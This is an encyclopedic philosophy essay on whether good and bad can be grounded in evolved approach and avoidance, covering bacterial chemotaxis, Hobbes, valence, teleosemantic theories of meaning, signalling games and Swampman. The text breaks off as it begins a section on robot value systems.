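# Can the concepts of good and bad be grounded in simple evolved approach and avoidance behaviour?

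## How a simple agent moves toward what helps it

Approach and avoidance are among the simplest things an organism does: it moves closer to something, or further away from it. Philosophers and psychologists have long suspected that these responses are connected to evaluative concepts such as good, bad, better and harmful, which are among the most disputed concepts people use. Evolutionary theory made this suspicion more specific. Long before any organism had words or thoughts, natural selection favoured organisms that went toward what tended to keep them alive and away from what tended to kill them. The concepts "good" and "bad" may be later, more elaborate forms of those responses. Some authors hold only that the responses explain where human evaluation came from. Others think they explain what evaluative words mean, and a few think they show what is in fact good.

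The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a useful first example because biologists can list nearly every part of the mechanism that moves it. It lives in the human gut and swims toward amino acids and sugars and away from alcohols and fatty acids, according to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*. Biologists call this chemotaxis, and use "taxis" for any movement that a stimulus steers. The cell has no brain and, on any ordinary understanding, no concepts. If its behaviour involves evaluation, that evaluation must lie in a handful of proteins or in the evolutionary history that produced them.

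### Runs, tumbles and a comparison over time

*E. coli* swims by rotating about six thin filaments called flagella. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes two modes of movement. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path. This movement, called a run, lasts about a second on average. When motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles roughly in place for about a tenth of a second. It then runs again in a new, roughly random direction. In chemically uniform water, the cell wanders with no overall direction.

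In a gradient of an attractant (a chemical toward which the cell tends to move), runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer. The cell gets closer to food only because these runs are longer, and it never turns toward the food.

To do even this, the cell must detect that the concentration is rising, which is hard for something so small. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated that in a gradient bacteria readily follow, the concentration differs by one part in ten thousand between the ends of a cell two micrometres long. At low concentrations, a small volume near either end would hold about 60 molecules, and that number fluctuates by about eight by chance. They therefore suspected that the cell compares concentrations at different times as it moves. To test this, they took swimming *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*,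 and mixed them into a different, uniform concentration of the amino acid serine within a fifth of a second. The cells then had no spatial gradient to detect and could respond only to the change over time. When serine rose from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam smoothly with almost no tumbling, which lasted as long as five minutes after some of the changes. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled constantly and recovered in about 12 seconds.

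Biochemists have since identified the molecules involved. Receptor proteins span the cell membrane, with a binding site outside and a signalling end inside. An enzyme at the inner end, CheA, passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse, so higher levels of it make the cell tumble more often. When an attractant molecule binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, the level of phosphorylated CheY falls, and the cell tumbles less often.

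On its own, this chain would respond only to the current concentration of attractant. A slower process lets the cell compare the present with the past. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the inner end of the receptor, and another, CheB, removes them. Each added tag pushes the receptor back toward its active state. Tagging lags behind binding by some seconds, so the tags reflect the concentration the cell met a little earlier. If more attractant is bound than the tags offset, conditions have improved, and the cell tumbles less until the tags catch up. Through this process, called adaptation, the cell returns to its ordinary rate of tumbling even though the concentration is now higher than before.

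Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back in time bacteria compare attractant levels. They tethered cells and recorded how the motors responded to small, controlled changes in attractant. The cells gave positive weight to levels over the past second and negative weight to levels over the three seconds before that, and responded to the difference. Mutants with defective CheR and CheB weighted the past second much as normal cells do but did not compare it with earlier levels.

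Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2026), in *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as an equation:

tumbling rate = (1/τ) × [1 − a ∫ R(t − t′) L(t′) dt′]

Here τ is the ordinary run time of about one second, L(t′) is the attractant concentration the cell met at an earlier time t′, and a is a small constant. R is the weighting curve, positive for the recent past and negative for the time before that. The positive and negative parts of the curve have equal areas, so if L has been constant for four seconds, the integral is zero whatever the value of L. The tumbling rate therefore responds to changes in concentration, and a cell in rich broth tumbles at the same rate as a cell in thin broth if the concentration around each is steady.

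Berg's account of what happens when conditions get worse differs from Macnab and Koshland's. Macnab and Koshland say that a cell tumbles more often as it moves down a gradient. Berg reports that cells ignore gradual declines below a threshold, so unfavourable runs keep their usual length, and he therefore calls *E. coli* an "optimist". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Macnab and Koshland's cells lost three quarters of their serine in a fifth of a second. Berg points out that cells in the wild never meet such an abrupt change, since diffusion smooths concentrations out. As Macnab and Koshland warned, "avoidance response" is a misleading name for the extra tumbling, because the new direction is random and may well be worse.

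### An illustrative calculation

A simplified case shows how such a crude rule produces steady progress. Suppose a cell can move only up or down a line, and the attractant gets more concentrated toward the top. The cell swims at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last an average of 1.2 seconds going up and 0.8 seconds going down, and after each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. These numbers are illustrative.

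An average upward run covers 24 micrometres and an average downward run 16. Since the cell makes as many of one as of the other, it gains 8 micrometres for every 2 seconds of swimming. In general,

drift = v (t_up − t_down) / (t_up + t_down) = 20 × 0.4 / 2.0 = 4 micrometres a second.

At that pace the cell climbs a millimetre in a little over four minutes, although half of its runs go the wrong way. If runs in both directions lasted one second, the drift would be zero.

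Only the ratio of the two run times matters, so the disagreement about optimism doesn't change the result. An "optimistic" cell with upward runs of 1.5 seconds and downward runs of 1.0 also drifts at 4 micrometres a second. A ratio of 1.5 is realistic for averages over many cells. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* cites that figure from earlier studies, but its own tracking of 23 single cells found a smaller average difference, and none in some cells.

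Real drift is slower than in the example. Tumbles lasting a tenth of a second each reduce it from 4 micrometres a second to about 3.6. Real cells also swim in three dimensions, and most runs go partly sideways. Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, models movement on a flat plane, where a run at angle θ to the gradient lasts τ₀(1 + αg cos θ) on average, g is the steepness of the gradient and α is the cell's sensitivity to it. Runs of 1.2 seconds straight up the gradient and 0.8 seconds straight down correspond to αg = 0.2. Averaged over all directions, the drift is vαg/2, or 2 micrometres a second. Berg's simulation in three dimensions, which also included the random buffeting that turns a cell off course, gave 1.7.

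Endres compares *E. coli* with a slime mould cell, which is larger and slower. The slime mould cell estimates which way the gradient points and then moves that way, so errors in the estimate send it in wrong directions. *E. coli* doesn't estimate the direction, and noise in its reading of the gradient makes some runs too long and others too short. In a shallow gradient, these errors cancel on average. This may be why the bacterium does well even though, according to one recent estimate that Endres discusses, it uses only about one percent of the information available to it.

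So the mechanism compares concentrations but contains no definition of good. No part of it represents food, health, survival or the cell's destination. It does not even register whether the present concentration is high. The receptors determine which chemicals the cell responds to, so there is some reason to say that they implicitly define what is good for it. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, explain that bacterial lineages can gain or lose particular receptors quickly while the signalling core stays the same, and that bacteria which acquired the ability to digest pollutants seem also to have evolved chemotaxis toward them. But this selectivity comes from the evolutionary history of the receptors, and the same comparison would move the cell toward something else if its receptors were different.

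### Benefit, signal, behaviour and feeling

The intuitive explanation that the bacterium swims toward sugar because sugar is good for it combines several claims, some of which can be true without the others.

A benefit is whatever actually helps an organism survive or reproduce. Biologists measure it as a contribution to fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave compared with its rivals. Colin and colleagues estimate that building and running flagella uses up to several percent of the protein and energy available to *E. coli*. In a well-stirred flask, where there are no gradients to follow, bacteria that make flagella can grow more slowly and gain nothing from swimming. Benefit therefore differs from function, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. Finding places with more food is plausibly a function of chemotaxis, and it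 remains one in the flask, even though chemotaxis uses energy there without helping the bacteria.

The evaluative signal is the internal state that makes the organism approach or avoid something. In *E. coli* the obvious candidate is the level of phosphorylated CheY. This level responds to whatever binds the cell's receptors, which is usually but not always a nutrient.

Berg describes a 1974 experiment in which an enzyme produced the attractant glutamate evenly throughout the liquid. As the concentration rose, the cells lengthened their runs in every direction. The signal had the same effect as in a cell climbing toward food, but these cells were not approaching anything, because the concentration was no higher in one place than another.

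The mechanism doesn't support the claim that the cell feels anything, since every step from receptor to motor works the same whether or not it does. Feeling is still the most tempting thing to add when describing the mechanism. Berg wrote that one might call the internal variable that sets the chance of a tumble in his simulation "happiness", and he put the word in quotation marks. Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* gives the cell's rule as "If life is getting better, enjoy it more", which is accurate only as a summary of the mathematics.

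Artificial agents add a fifth item, reward, which is the number that designers build a learning agent to increase. It need not coincide with any of the other four. In *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025) simulated swimmers that began with random runs and tumbles and received a reward only on reaching a circular target. At first, about 0.6% reached it in the time allowed. Swimmers that could sense only their distance from the target, which stood in for concentration, improved to about 20% after a million attempts and were still improving slowly. Others received one extra bit of information, indicating whether they were closer to the target than one time step earlier. About 94% of these succeeded after half as many attempts. They had learned to run longer when getting closer and to stop sooner when not, much as bacteria do. The extra bit guides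 the agent's movement from moment to moment, while the reward arrives only at the end. Neither benefits the agent, because it does not eat, grow or die.

Pramanik and colleagues set up their simulated agent differently. It learns to minimise a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), and they define the cost of tumbling as the weighted comparison that experimenters had measured in *E. coli*. They thus use the bacterium's evolved signal as the standard by which the agent learns. Their agent also secretes the attractant it follows, so it can create a concentration peak around itself and stay trapped there.

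| | *E. coli* | Simulated swimmer of Tovazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | More food, and so more growth and division, in some environments | None |
| Signal | Level of phosphorylated CheY | Whether the last step brought it closer |
| Behaviour | Longer runs up the gradient | Longer runs toward the target |
| Feeling | No evidence in the mechanism | No evidence in the mechanism |
| Reward | None that the cell learns from | Given on reaching the target |

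### Earlier attempts to connect the two

In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that a man calls good "whatsoever is the object of any mans Appetite or Desire" and calls the object of his aversion evil. For Hobbes, appetite is physical. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the internal beginning of approach behaviour, and aversion as the small inner movements that start an evasive action. On his account, displeasure arises when something hinders the body's "vital motion", and the creature then tries to counteract the hindrance. Hobbes thus built a theory of value on approach and avoidance two centuries before Darwin, but he did not explain why bodies are attracted to the things that attract them. He also accepted that good and evil are relative to the speaker. Since bodies differ and are always changing, he thought, people could hardly all desire the same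 thing, and even one person would not always desire it.

Psychology adopted the term "valence" in the 1930s. *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti, 2005) traces it to the German psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote of an object's *Aufforderungscharakter*, its character of inviting an action. The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed "valence" as the translation. Objects with positive valence attract an organism and those with negative valence repel it, and an object can gain or lose valence as the organism's needs change. Lewin would count a child who walks away from a toy to fetch a tool for reaching it as approaching the toy, because he did not equate approach with physical direction. The bacterium has no counterpart to this, because a four-second comparison cannot represent a detour.

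In 1959 the animal psychologist T. C. Schneirla applied the word "valence", previously used for objects, to behaviour. Colombetti reports that positive valence in his usage covers approach, retaining, tolerance and acquisition, and negative valence covers withdrawal, escape, refusal and aggression. Emotion researchers later used "valence" for how good or bad an experience feels, which is now its most familiar sense. Colombetti objects that writers switch between these uses without noticing, for example by assuming that whatever an animal approaches must feel pleasant to it. The word's use has since broadened further, and *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) distinguishes five kinds of valence in human appraisals, from pleasantness to moral goodness.

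Some researchers also apply the word "valence" to bacteria. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) does so in a broad biological sense that requires only attraction, repulsion or neutrality, and distinguishes this from a narrower human sense that adds an appraisal of the thing as good or not good. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) likewise uses "valence" for any evaluation of a stimulus as favourable or unfavourable to a system's persistence. These definitions are legitimate, but having valence in the broad sense is not evidence that bacteria feel anything or judge anything to be good.

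### Three things "grounding" can mean

The proposal that approach and avoidance ground the concepts of good and bad is similarly ambiguous. It may be a claim about where these concepts came from, what they mean or what authority they have, and each claim would need different evidence to support it.

A claim about origin explains how organisms came to evaluate things at all. For example, Shuman and colleagues suggest that humans may have evolved to like sweetness because sugar is an easily detected, if rough, sign that something is edible. Evidence from comparative biology and genetics can confirm or refute such a claim, which may be true whatever anyone means by "good".

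To make a claim about meaning is to say why a signal or a word stands for one thing and not another. When the level of phosphorylated CheY falls in a swimming cell, the change might mean that attractant is rising, that food is near, or simply "keep going". The chemistry is the same on all three readings, so it can't determine which is correct. Some theories appeal instead to the history of selection, and others to what keeps the cell alive now. Words are harder to explain, because people call things good that they do not want and want things that they call bad. Anyone defending Hobbes's definition has to treat such remarks as confused or insincere, or find a hidden appetite behind each of them.

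A standard has authority if it gives someone a reason to act, beyond describing what they do or what selection favoured. Even if the evolutionary account of sweetness is correct in every detail, and a sweet taste means "eat this", a person with diabetes can accept both points and still have good reason not to eat the cake. Hobbes's definition has the same problem when two people disagree. If one has an appetite for a thing and the other an aversion to it, the first can correctly call it "good" and the second "evil" by his account, but the definition gives neither of them a reason to defer to the other.

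## The view that selection history gives the signal its meaning

The chemistry of *E. coli* doesn't determine whether a fall in phosphorylated CheY means that attractant is rising, that food is ahead or that the cell should keep swimming. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that say a signal's meaning depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Its defenders think the evolutionary history of those systems determines which of these the signal means.

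### Functions and mistakes

Teleosemanticists usually take a function to be an effect that selection favoured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes an influential definition of this kind by the philosopher Karen Neander. On this view, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

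A theory of meaning must allow for error, because a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. Suppose a mental state meant whatever caused it. If a small fox caused Joan to think she saw a cat, small foxes would be among the causes of that thought, so it would mean "cat or small fox" and would be true. A theory that appeals to functions can distinguish what a state is for from whatever happens to cause it.

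The most influential version is Ruth Millikan's. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) and in earlier work, she explains misrepresentation as the failure of a function. On her theory, every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The meaning of the splash depends on the past occasions when diving after a splash helped beavers survive, and so helped the response to spread. Diving helped on those occasions because danger was nearby, and on other occasions it only wasted energy. The splash therefore means danger, and it is false when there is none.

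A signal can be false most of the time and still keep its meaning. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines vervet monkeys that give their "eagle" call at clouds and aeroplanes far more often than at eagles. Selection could well favour these monkeys, because looking up needlessly takes little effort and missing an eagle can be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because the false alarms bring no advantage. Papineau compares this to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

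Papineau gives the idea a general form. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. In *E. coli*, the receptors and CheA would be the producer and the flagellar motors the consumer. R is the fall in phosphorylated CheY, B is a longer run, and E is reaching more food, so C is that there is more food ahead. Berg describes an experiment in which glutamate rose everywhere at once. On this formula the signal was false in that experiment, even though every molecule worked normally.

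### Whether cause or use fixes the meaning

Papineau and Millikan both explain a signal's meaning mainly by how it is used, though Millikan's later work gives more weight to the signal's producer. For creatures that have desires, Papineau starts with the desires. On his account, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it will satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief they are acting on is that there is food in the fridge.

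Other teleosemanticists begin with what causes the signal. Fred Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, but some marine bacteria raised a difficulty. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's field and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske could find nothing in the bacteria's history to decide between these functions, since their ancestors found the sediment by following the field. He concluded that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing could represent it determinately. As a general requirement, this would have ruled out innate perception,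 and he later seems to have dropped it.

Neander also starts from causes but doesn't require learning. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever selection favoured the system for responding to. If a chain of causes leads to the state, and the system responds to the nearer causes as a means of responding to a more distant one, the state represents the more distant one. But the system must be causally sensitive to whatever it represents. A frog can't see nutritional value, so its visual states can't represent it.

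Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them an inner state that responds to red and makes it approach red things. At dawn it climbs a hill toward the red sunrise and so escapes the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way", while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski finds Millikan's reading absurd, because a kimu might never have met a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag among them.

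Papineau replies that the intuition depends on imagining the kimu with a general visual system that could also help them find apples or avoid blood. States in such a system might well represent red. But if the state only ever takes the kimu away from danger, he finds it natural enough to read it as being about danger. This is a good reply for the kimu as Pietroski first describes them, and *E. coli* is closer to those kimu than to an animal with general-purpose vision. The reply is weaker as a defence of use-based theories in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and others object that vision scientists explain how animals recognise useful objects by first assuming that the animals represent surface features such as edges and motion.

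Nicholas Shea's theory draws on both sides. It requires inner states that relate to the environment in a way the system can use, such as by correlating with some feature of it. These states must also help to produce outcomes that selection, learning or a past contribution to survival has stabilised. Finally, the system must reach the same outcome from more than one kind of input. A plant meets this last condition if it closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light, but not if it responds only to temperature. *E. coli* probably meets it too, since it follows many different chemicals.

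### A signalling game with food and toxin

The signalling game is a simple model that makes the roles of cause and use easier to separate. David Lewis introduced it in 1969 to explain how conventions of meaning could arise between rational agents. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection, so the model could also apply to agents that don't think.

Suppose the world contains either food or toxin, each half the time. A sender can detect which it is and send one of two signals, call them F and T. A receiver detects only the signal and either approaches or avoids. Both get the same payoff:

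| | Approach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 |
| Toxin | 0 | 1 |

The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen combinations. Two of them earn a payoff of 1 every time. In one, the sender uses F for food and T for toxin, and the receiver approaches on F and avoids on T. In the other, the signals are swapped, so nothing about the signals themselves suits them to their meanings. Two combinations always earn 0, because the receiver does the wrong thing in both states. The other twelve earn ½ on average. According to Skyrms, when the states are equally likely, almost every starting population evolves to one of the two successful systems.

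Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets out Skyrms's measure of how much information a signal carries about the state of the world:

information = Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

The probability of food is ½ before the signal and 1 after F. The sum is therefore 1 × log₂(1/½), or one bit, which is the amount needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. By the same calculation, F also carries one bit about what the receiver will do, because the receiver approaches half the time overall and always after F.

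In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out that a signal carries just as much information when the receiver always performs the worst act as when it performs the best one. A receiver that approaches on T and avoids on F would earn nothing, yet each signal would still carry one bit about the state and one about the act. They therefore define a further kind of content, functional content, which exists only at an equilibrium that selection maintains. It consists of the states in which the signal leads to better payoffs than the players could get without signals, because those better payoffs keep the system in place. Without signals, the receiver's best option would be to perform the same act every time, which earns ½. F raises this to 1 when there is food, so the functional content of F is food.

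The two kinds of content differ once the sender makes mistakes. Suppose the sender always produces T for toxin but also produces it for a fifth of the food, and that selection can't improve its detector. T then occurs on 60 percent of occasions, and on a sixth of those there is food. Its informational content is a mixture, five parts toxin to one part food, and it carries only 0.35 bits about the state. But T yields a payoff above ½ only when there is toxin, so its functional content is toxin alone. When the sender produces T for food, the signal is false. This is a numerical version of Millikan's beaver example, and it shows why a count of bits can't replace an account of what selection has maintained.

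### Describing and directing at once

At the successful equilibrium, F is as good a guide to what the receiver will do as to what the world is like. Millikan argues that simple signals of this kind have both indicative and imperative content. She illustrates the difference with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. As an inventory, the list is indicative, and if it doesn't match the bag, the list is wrong. As a shopping list, it is imperative, and a mismatch means that the shopper bought the wrong things. A pushmi-pullyu representation, named after a Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end, both describes the world and directs action.

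Millikan's main example is a hen's food call. Selection favoured the call because it brings chicks to food, so it has the imperative content "come here now and eat". It can do this only if there is food, so it also has the indicative content "here's food now". The call leads the chick directly to walk over, without the chick first forming a belief about where the food is, combining it with a desire to eat and deciding to go. Millikan therefore regards such signals as more primitive than beliefs or desires, rather than as a combination of the two. A creature that can store a fact for later, or hold a goal it does not yet know how to reach, needs some way of combining facts with goals.

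This fits the bacterium well. A fall in phosphorylated CheY would mean both "more food ahead" and "keep swimming", and the cell cannot accept one without the other. It also fits the signalling game better than the idea that signals carry information about acts. Godfrey-Smith sees no point in informing a receiver about the probabilities of its own actions, and says simple signals seem to have imperative content instead. If a receiver stays put, it falsifies a prediction that it will approach but only disobeys a command to do so.

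It is harder to explain how anything more sophisticated could develop from such signals. Suppose the receiver is hungry half the time and ignores food when it is full. F still carries one bit about the state but only about 0.21 bits about the act. With more needs and more possible acts, F's link to any one act would weaken further. Papineau and Millikan have both suggested that a state that no longer serves any particular routine becomes purely indicative.

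Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that teleosemantics leaves no room for purely indicative representations. On the standard version, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect. If having such an effect is enough for imperative content, every representation must have it, even a belief about the distant past. Limiting the claim to signals closely linked to behaviour does not help, he argues, because a signal needs some effect on its consumer to have a determinate indicative content. His argument doesn't count against the claim that signals in hens or bacteria have pushmi-pullyu content. But it leaves any account on which the human concept of good grew out of such signals without an explanation of how people can call a thing good without intending to approach it.

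### Chemical, food, energy or fitness?

Critics of teleosemantics have long objected that selection history does not pick out a single content. The standard case is a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Jerry Fodor argued that one can equally well describe the frog's visual system as selected to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things, because the frog's ancestors caught flies by snapping at such things. A frog that snaps at a passing speck of dirt has made a mistake only under the first description.

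An obvious reply is that specks of dirt never fed a frog. But the same reasoning applies to what happens after the catch. Catching a fly helps a frog only if the frog swallows it and the nutrients reach its blood, and this matters to selection only if the frog reproduces. The signal might therefore mean "fly", "stomach filler", "nutrients" or even "reproduction enhancer".

Papineau stops this slide with Neander's idea that each component of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is there to produce. A heart that pumps properly is doing its job even if failing lungs leave the blood without oxygen. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught a fly, even if a faulty stomach can't digest it. Someone could object that the signal belongs just as much to a larger system for digesting prey. Papineau answers that the signal appears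 as a component only when we analyse the prey-catching system itself into parts. He had earlier held that the frog's signal had no determinate content, but this argument changed his mind.

Neander uses the same notion of function but reaches a different answer. On her theory, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt represents it correctly, as something small, dark and moving. A frog with a damaged thalamus that snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs misrepresents what it snaps at. The right-hand column below extends each rule to *E. coli*.

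| | The frog's signal | The fall in phosphorylated CheY |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | More attractant this way |
| Papineau | A flying insect | More food this way |
| Millikan | Frog food | More food this way |

All three rules exclude energy and fitness from the signal's meaning, because other proteins take in nutrients and extract energy from them, and every part of the cell contributes to fitness. The rules disagree about a cell that follows a chemical that binds its receptors but can't feed it. Neander counts the signal as true, because the cell is moving toward more attractant, while Papineau and Millikan count it as false. Experiments can't settle this, since both sides accept the same facts about the cell and its ancestors. Karl Bergman has argued that such indeterminacy is harmless, more like the vagueness of "bald" than a total absence of meaning.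 This seems the most reasonable position for a bacterium, as nothing in its behaviour depends on which rule is right.

More importantly for the concept of good, all three philosophers can make the signal's content determinate only by giving up the reading on which it means fitness or benefit. That reading is the closest to "this is good for me." Benefit still explains why the signal has a meaning, without being that meaning.

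Tyler Burge would reject this approach. He argues that saying bacteria represent things explains nothing that the biology does not already explain, and that any theory implying they do must be too liberal. Artiga, among others, defends the view that bacteria can represent things. Peter Schulte would require perceptual constancy for representation, such as the ability to register an object's size as the same at different distances. By that stricter standard, *E. coli* would probably represent nothing, and the evolutionary account of meaning would have to begin with more complex animals.

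### Swampman

Donald Davidson supplied the other standard objection in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules there assembling, by coincidence, into an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and fools the man's family, but no part of him has a history of selection. His heart therefore has no function, and if functions determine meaning, his thoughts are not about anything, which most people find hard to believe.

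Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman would have no thoughts. They compare this with the discovery that water is H₂O. Before modern chemistry, people could imagine water made of something else, but such water was never possible. On their view, a Swampman with thoughts is also impossible. It seems possible because in ordinary life anything so well organised has a history.

Papineau gives a less drastic answer. He says teleosemantics describes what representations in the actual world have in common, and all of them have a history of selection, so an imaginary Swampman is no evidence against it. He concedes that a real Swampman would make teleosemantics false. Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because if a being without a history of selection could have thoughts, then having thoughts can't consist in having such a history.

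Critics can also say that representation matters because it explains success. A true belief about where the lobsters are explains why someone catches lobsters, whatever the origin of the person's brain. Papineau replies that nobody would gain by defining a watch as anything portable that keeps time, designed or not, since all watches have designers and one can hardly understand how they work without considering what the designers intended. This is a good argument for using history as evidence about how a mechanism works, but a weaker one for the claim that history creates meaning. Papineau himself calls the point about understanding mechanisms heuristic.

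A swamp bacterium, a chance duplicate of *E. coli*, raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. It would swim up a gradient of serine and might divide sooner as a result, but on the historical account its signals would have no meaning. After enough generations in which poor swimmers left fewer descendants, the same molecular state would have a meaning in its descendants, even if they worked exactly as the first cell did. Yet more food would have benefited the first cell just as much as its descendants, so benefit does not seem to depend on history as meaning is supposed to. Some philosophers keep the link between function and meaning but define function by what a trait contributes now.

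### Meaning as optimization

Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, has proposed a more general theory that need not involve biology. In the post *Teleosemantics!* he suggests that a symbol means what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". This is meant to explain why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. The map and the territory carry the same information about each other, but the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory. On this theory, a statement is false when it fails to match what someone or something has optimized it to reflect.

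The definition suits indicative content better than imperative content. A command such as "keep swimming" does not reflect anything, so its meaning must come from something else. Demski also argues that agents can mean something even if they choose everything they say for its consequences. Such agents may seem never to optimize for accuracy, but accuracy can be a reliable subgoal. Similarly, natural selection favours accurate signals only where accuracy increases fitness.

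In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizing process produced it, and structurally optimized if treating it as optimized helps to predict what it is like. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense. The same is true of a cloud of gas whose atoms happen for an instant to spell "1+1=2", so anyone who grants meaning to Swampman's thoughts on these grounds must also grant it to the gas. Demski does not insist on either granting or denying meaning in these cases. He adds that even if meaning requires historical optimization, Swampman's thoughts would soon acquire meaning, because his brain would begin to correct them against his surroundings.

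James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that the structural sense abandons teleosemantics. He would keep Millikan's producers and consumers but define them by what they do now, which means giving up the claim that selection history gives signals their meaning. This avoids Demski's dilemma because Swampman has both a producer and a consumer, while the gas has no producer.

*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, between Ramana, Steve and John, offers one way to make the structural sense precise. John suggests that an object is well modelled as optimized for a goal if the shortest program that generates it has the form "find whatever best achieves this goal, within these constraints". His example is a neural network trained to play Go, whose many weights can be described much more briefly by giving its design and training goal. Steve replies that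 the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might compress anything, including a rock. John answers that we should count only the compression that a goal adds to what the observer already knows, which makes function depend partly on the observer.

Trained networks do not need the structural sense, because they have a selection history. Demski notes that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score, optimizes a language model much as evolution optimized the people who wrote the procedure. Teleosemanticists who count learning as a kind of selection can therefore allow that a network's internal states have content, whether or not the network feels anything. That content depends on what training rewarded. A model's statements have the kind of history Demski's definition requires if training rewarded accuracy, but not if it rewarded whatever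 convinces the reader, even if the wording is the same. Demski partly avoids this problem by letting words keep the meaning that a community of speakers maintains, which is also how he explains why a lie has meaning.

The simulated swimmers of Tovazzi and colleagues are a simpler case. Training shaped their response to the extra bit that indicated whether they were getting closer to the target. Under Papineau's formula, this bit therefore has a clear meaning, "the target is this way", and it is false whenever the target is in another direction.

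### Whether the signal evaluates anything

If teleosemantics is right about the bacterium, the fall in phosphorylated CheY means "more food ahead, keep swimming". The first half is a description and the second is a response, and neither includes the idea that food is good.

In the signalling game, good and bad outcomes appear only in the payoffs. The payoffs explain why the signals F and T acquire their contents, but those contents consist of states and acts. If we replaced food and toxin with a predator on the left and a predator on the right, and made the acts running right and running left, the payoffs and the number of bits would be the same, but nobody would translate either signal as "good" or "bad".

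A defender of evaluative content can reply that real signals group many things together. *E. coli* swims toward several amino acids and sugars, and the same protein relays the signal to the motors in each case. These chemicals differ in structure, but following any of them usually helped the cell's ancestors grow. "Better this way" might then be a more natural translation than a long list of compounds. Shea and colleagues' definition would instead make the list the signal's content, since it assigns a disjunctive content to any signal that several states help to maintain. But even if "better" is the right translation, it only means "more of what helped ancestral cells grow". A biologist could report that fact about a harmful bacterium without approving of its growth.

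Human evaluation also has a wider role than any signal in *E. coli*. Someone who judges a meal to be good may eat it, save it, recommend it, or refuse it and still think it good. Millikan doubts that "directive" and "descriptive" are enough to capture such attitudes. She discusses words like "rude" and "graceful", which seem both to describe a thing and to prescribe an attitude toward it. She tentatively proposes that they describe a thing's power to produce the attitude in people like the speaker and hearer, and also serve to produce it. But she says she is unsure how her framework should explain the attitude itself, which is what a theory of evaluation most needs to explain.

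The fact that signals can be correct or incorrect does not ground good and bad either. Teleosemanticists say that a signal is "supposed to" occur when there is food ahead, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they generally agree that such norms are descriptive and that no "ought" follows from them without a further premise. The simulated swimmers' signals can be right or wrong by the same kind of standard, although nothing is good or bad for the swimmers.

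## The view that staying alive sets the standard

Reaching the target counts as success for the simulated swimmers only because Tovazzi and colleagues chose it. Some roboticists have tried to make evaluation more the machine's own by building in a "value system", a separate part of the controller that produces a signal when things go well. The signal strengthens the connections that produced the robot's latest action. For a robot learning to reach, the signal might rise when its hand comes close to an object.

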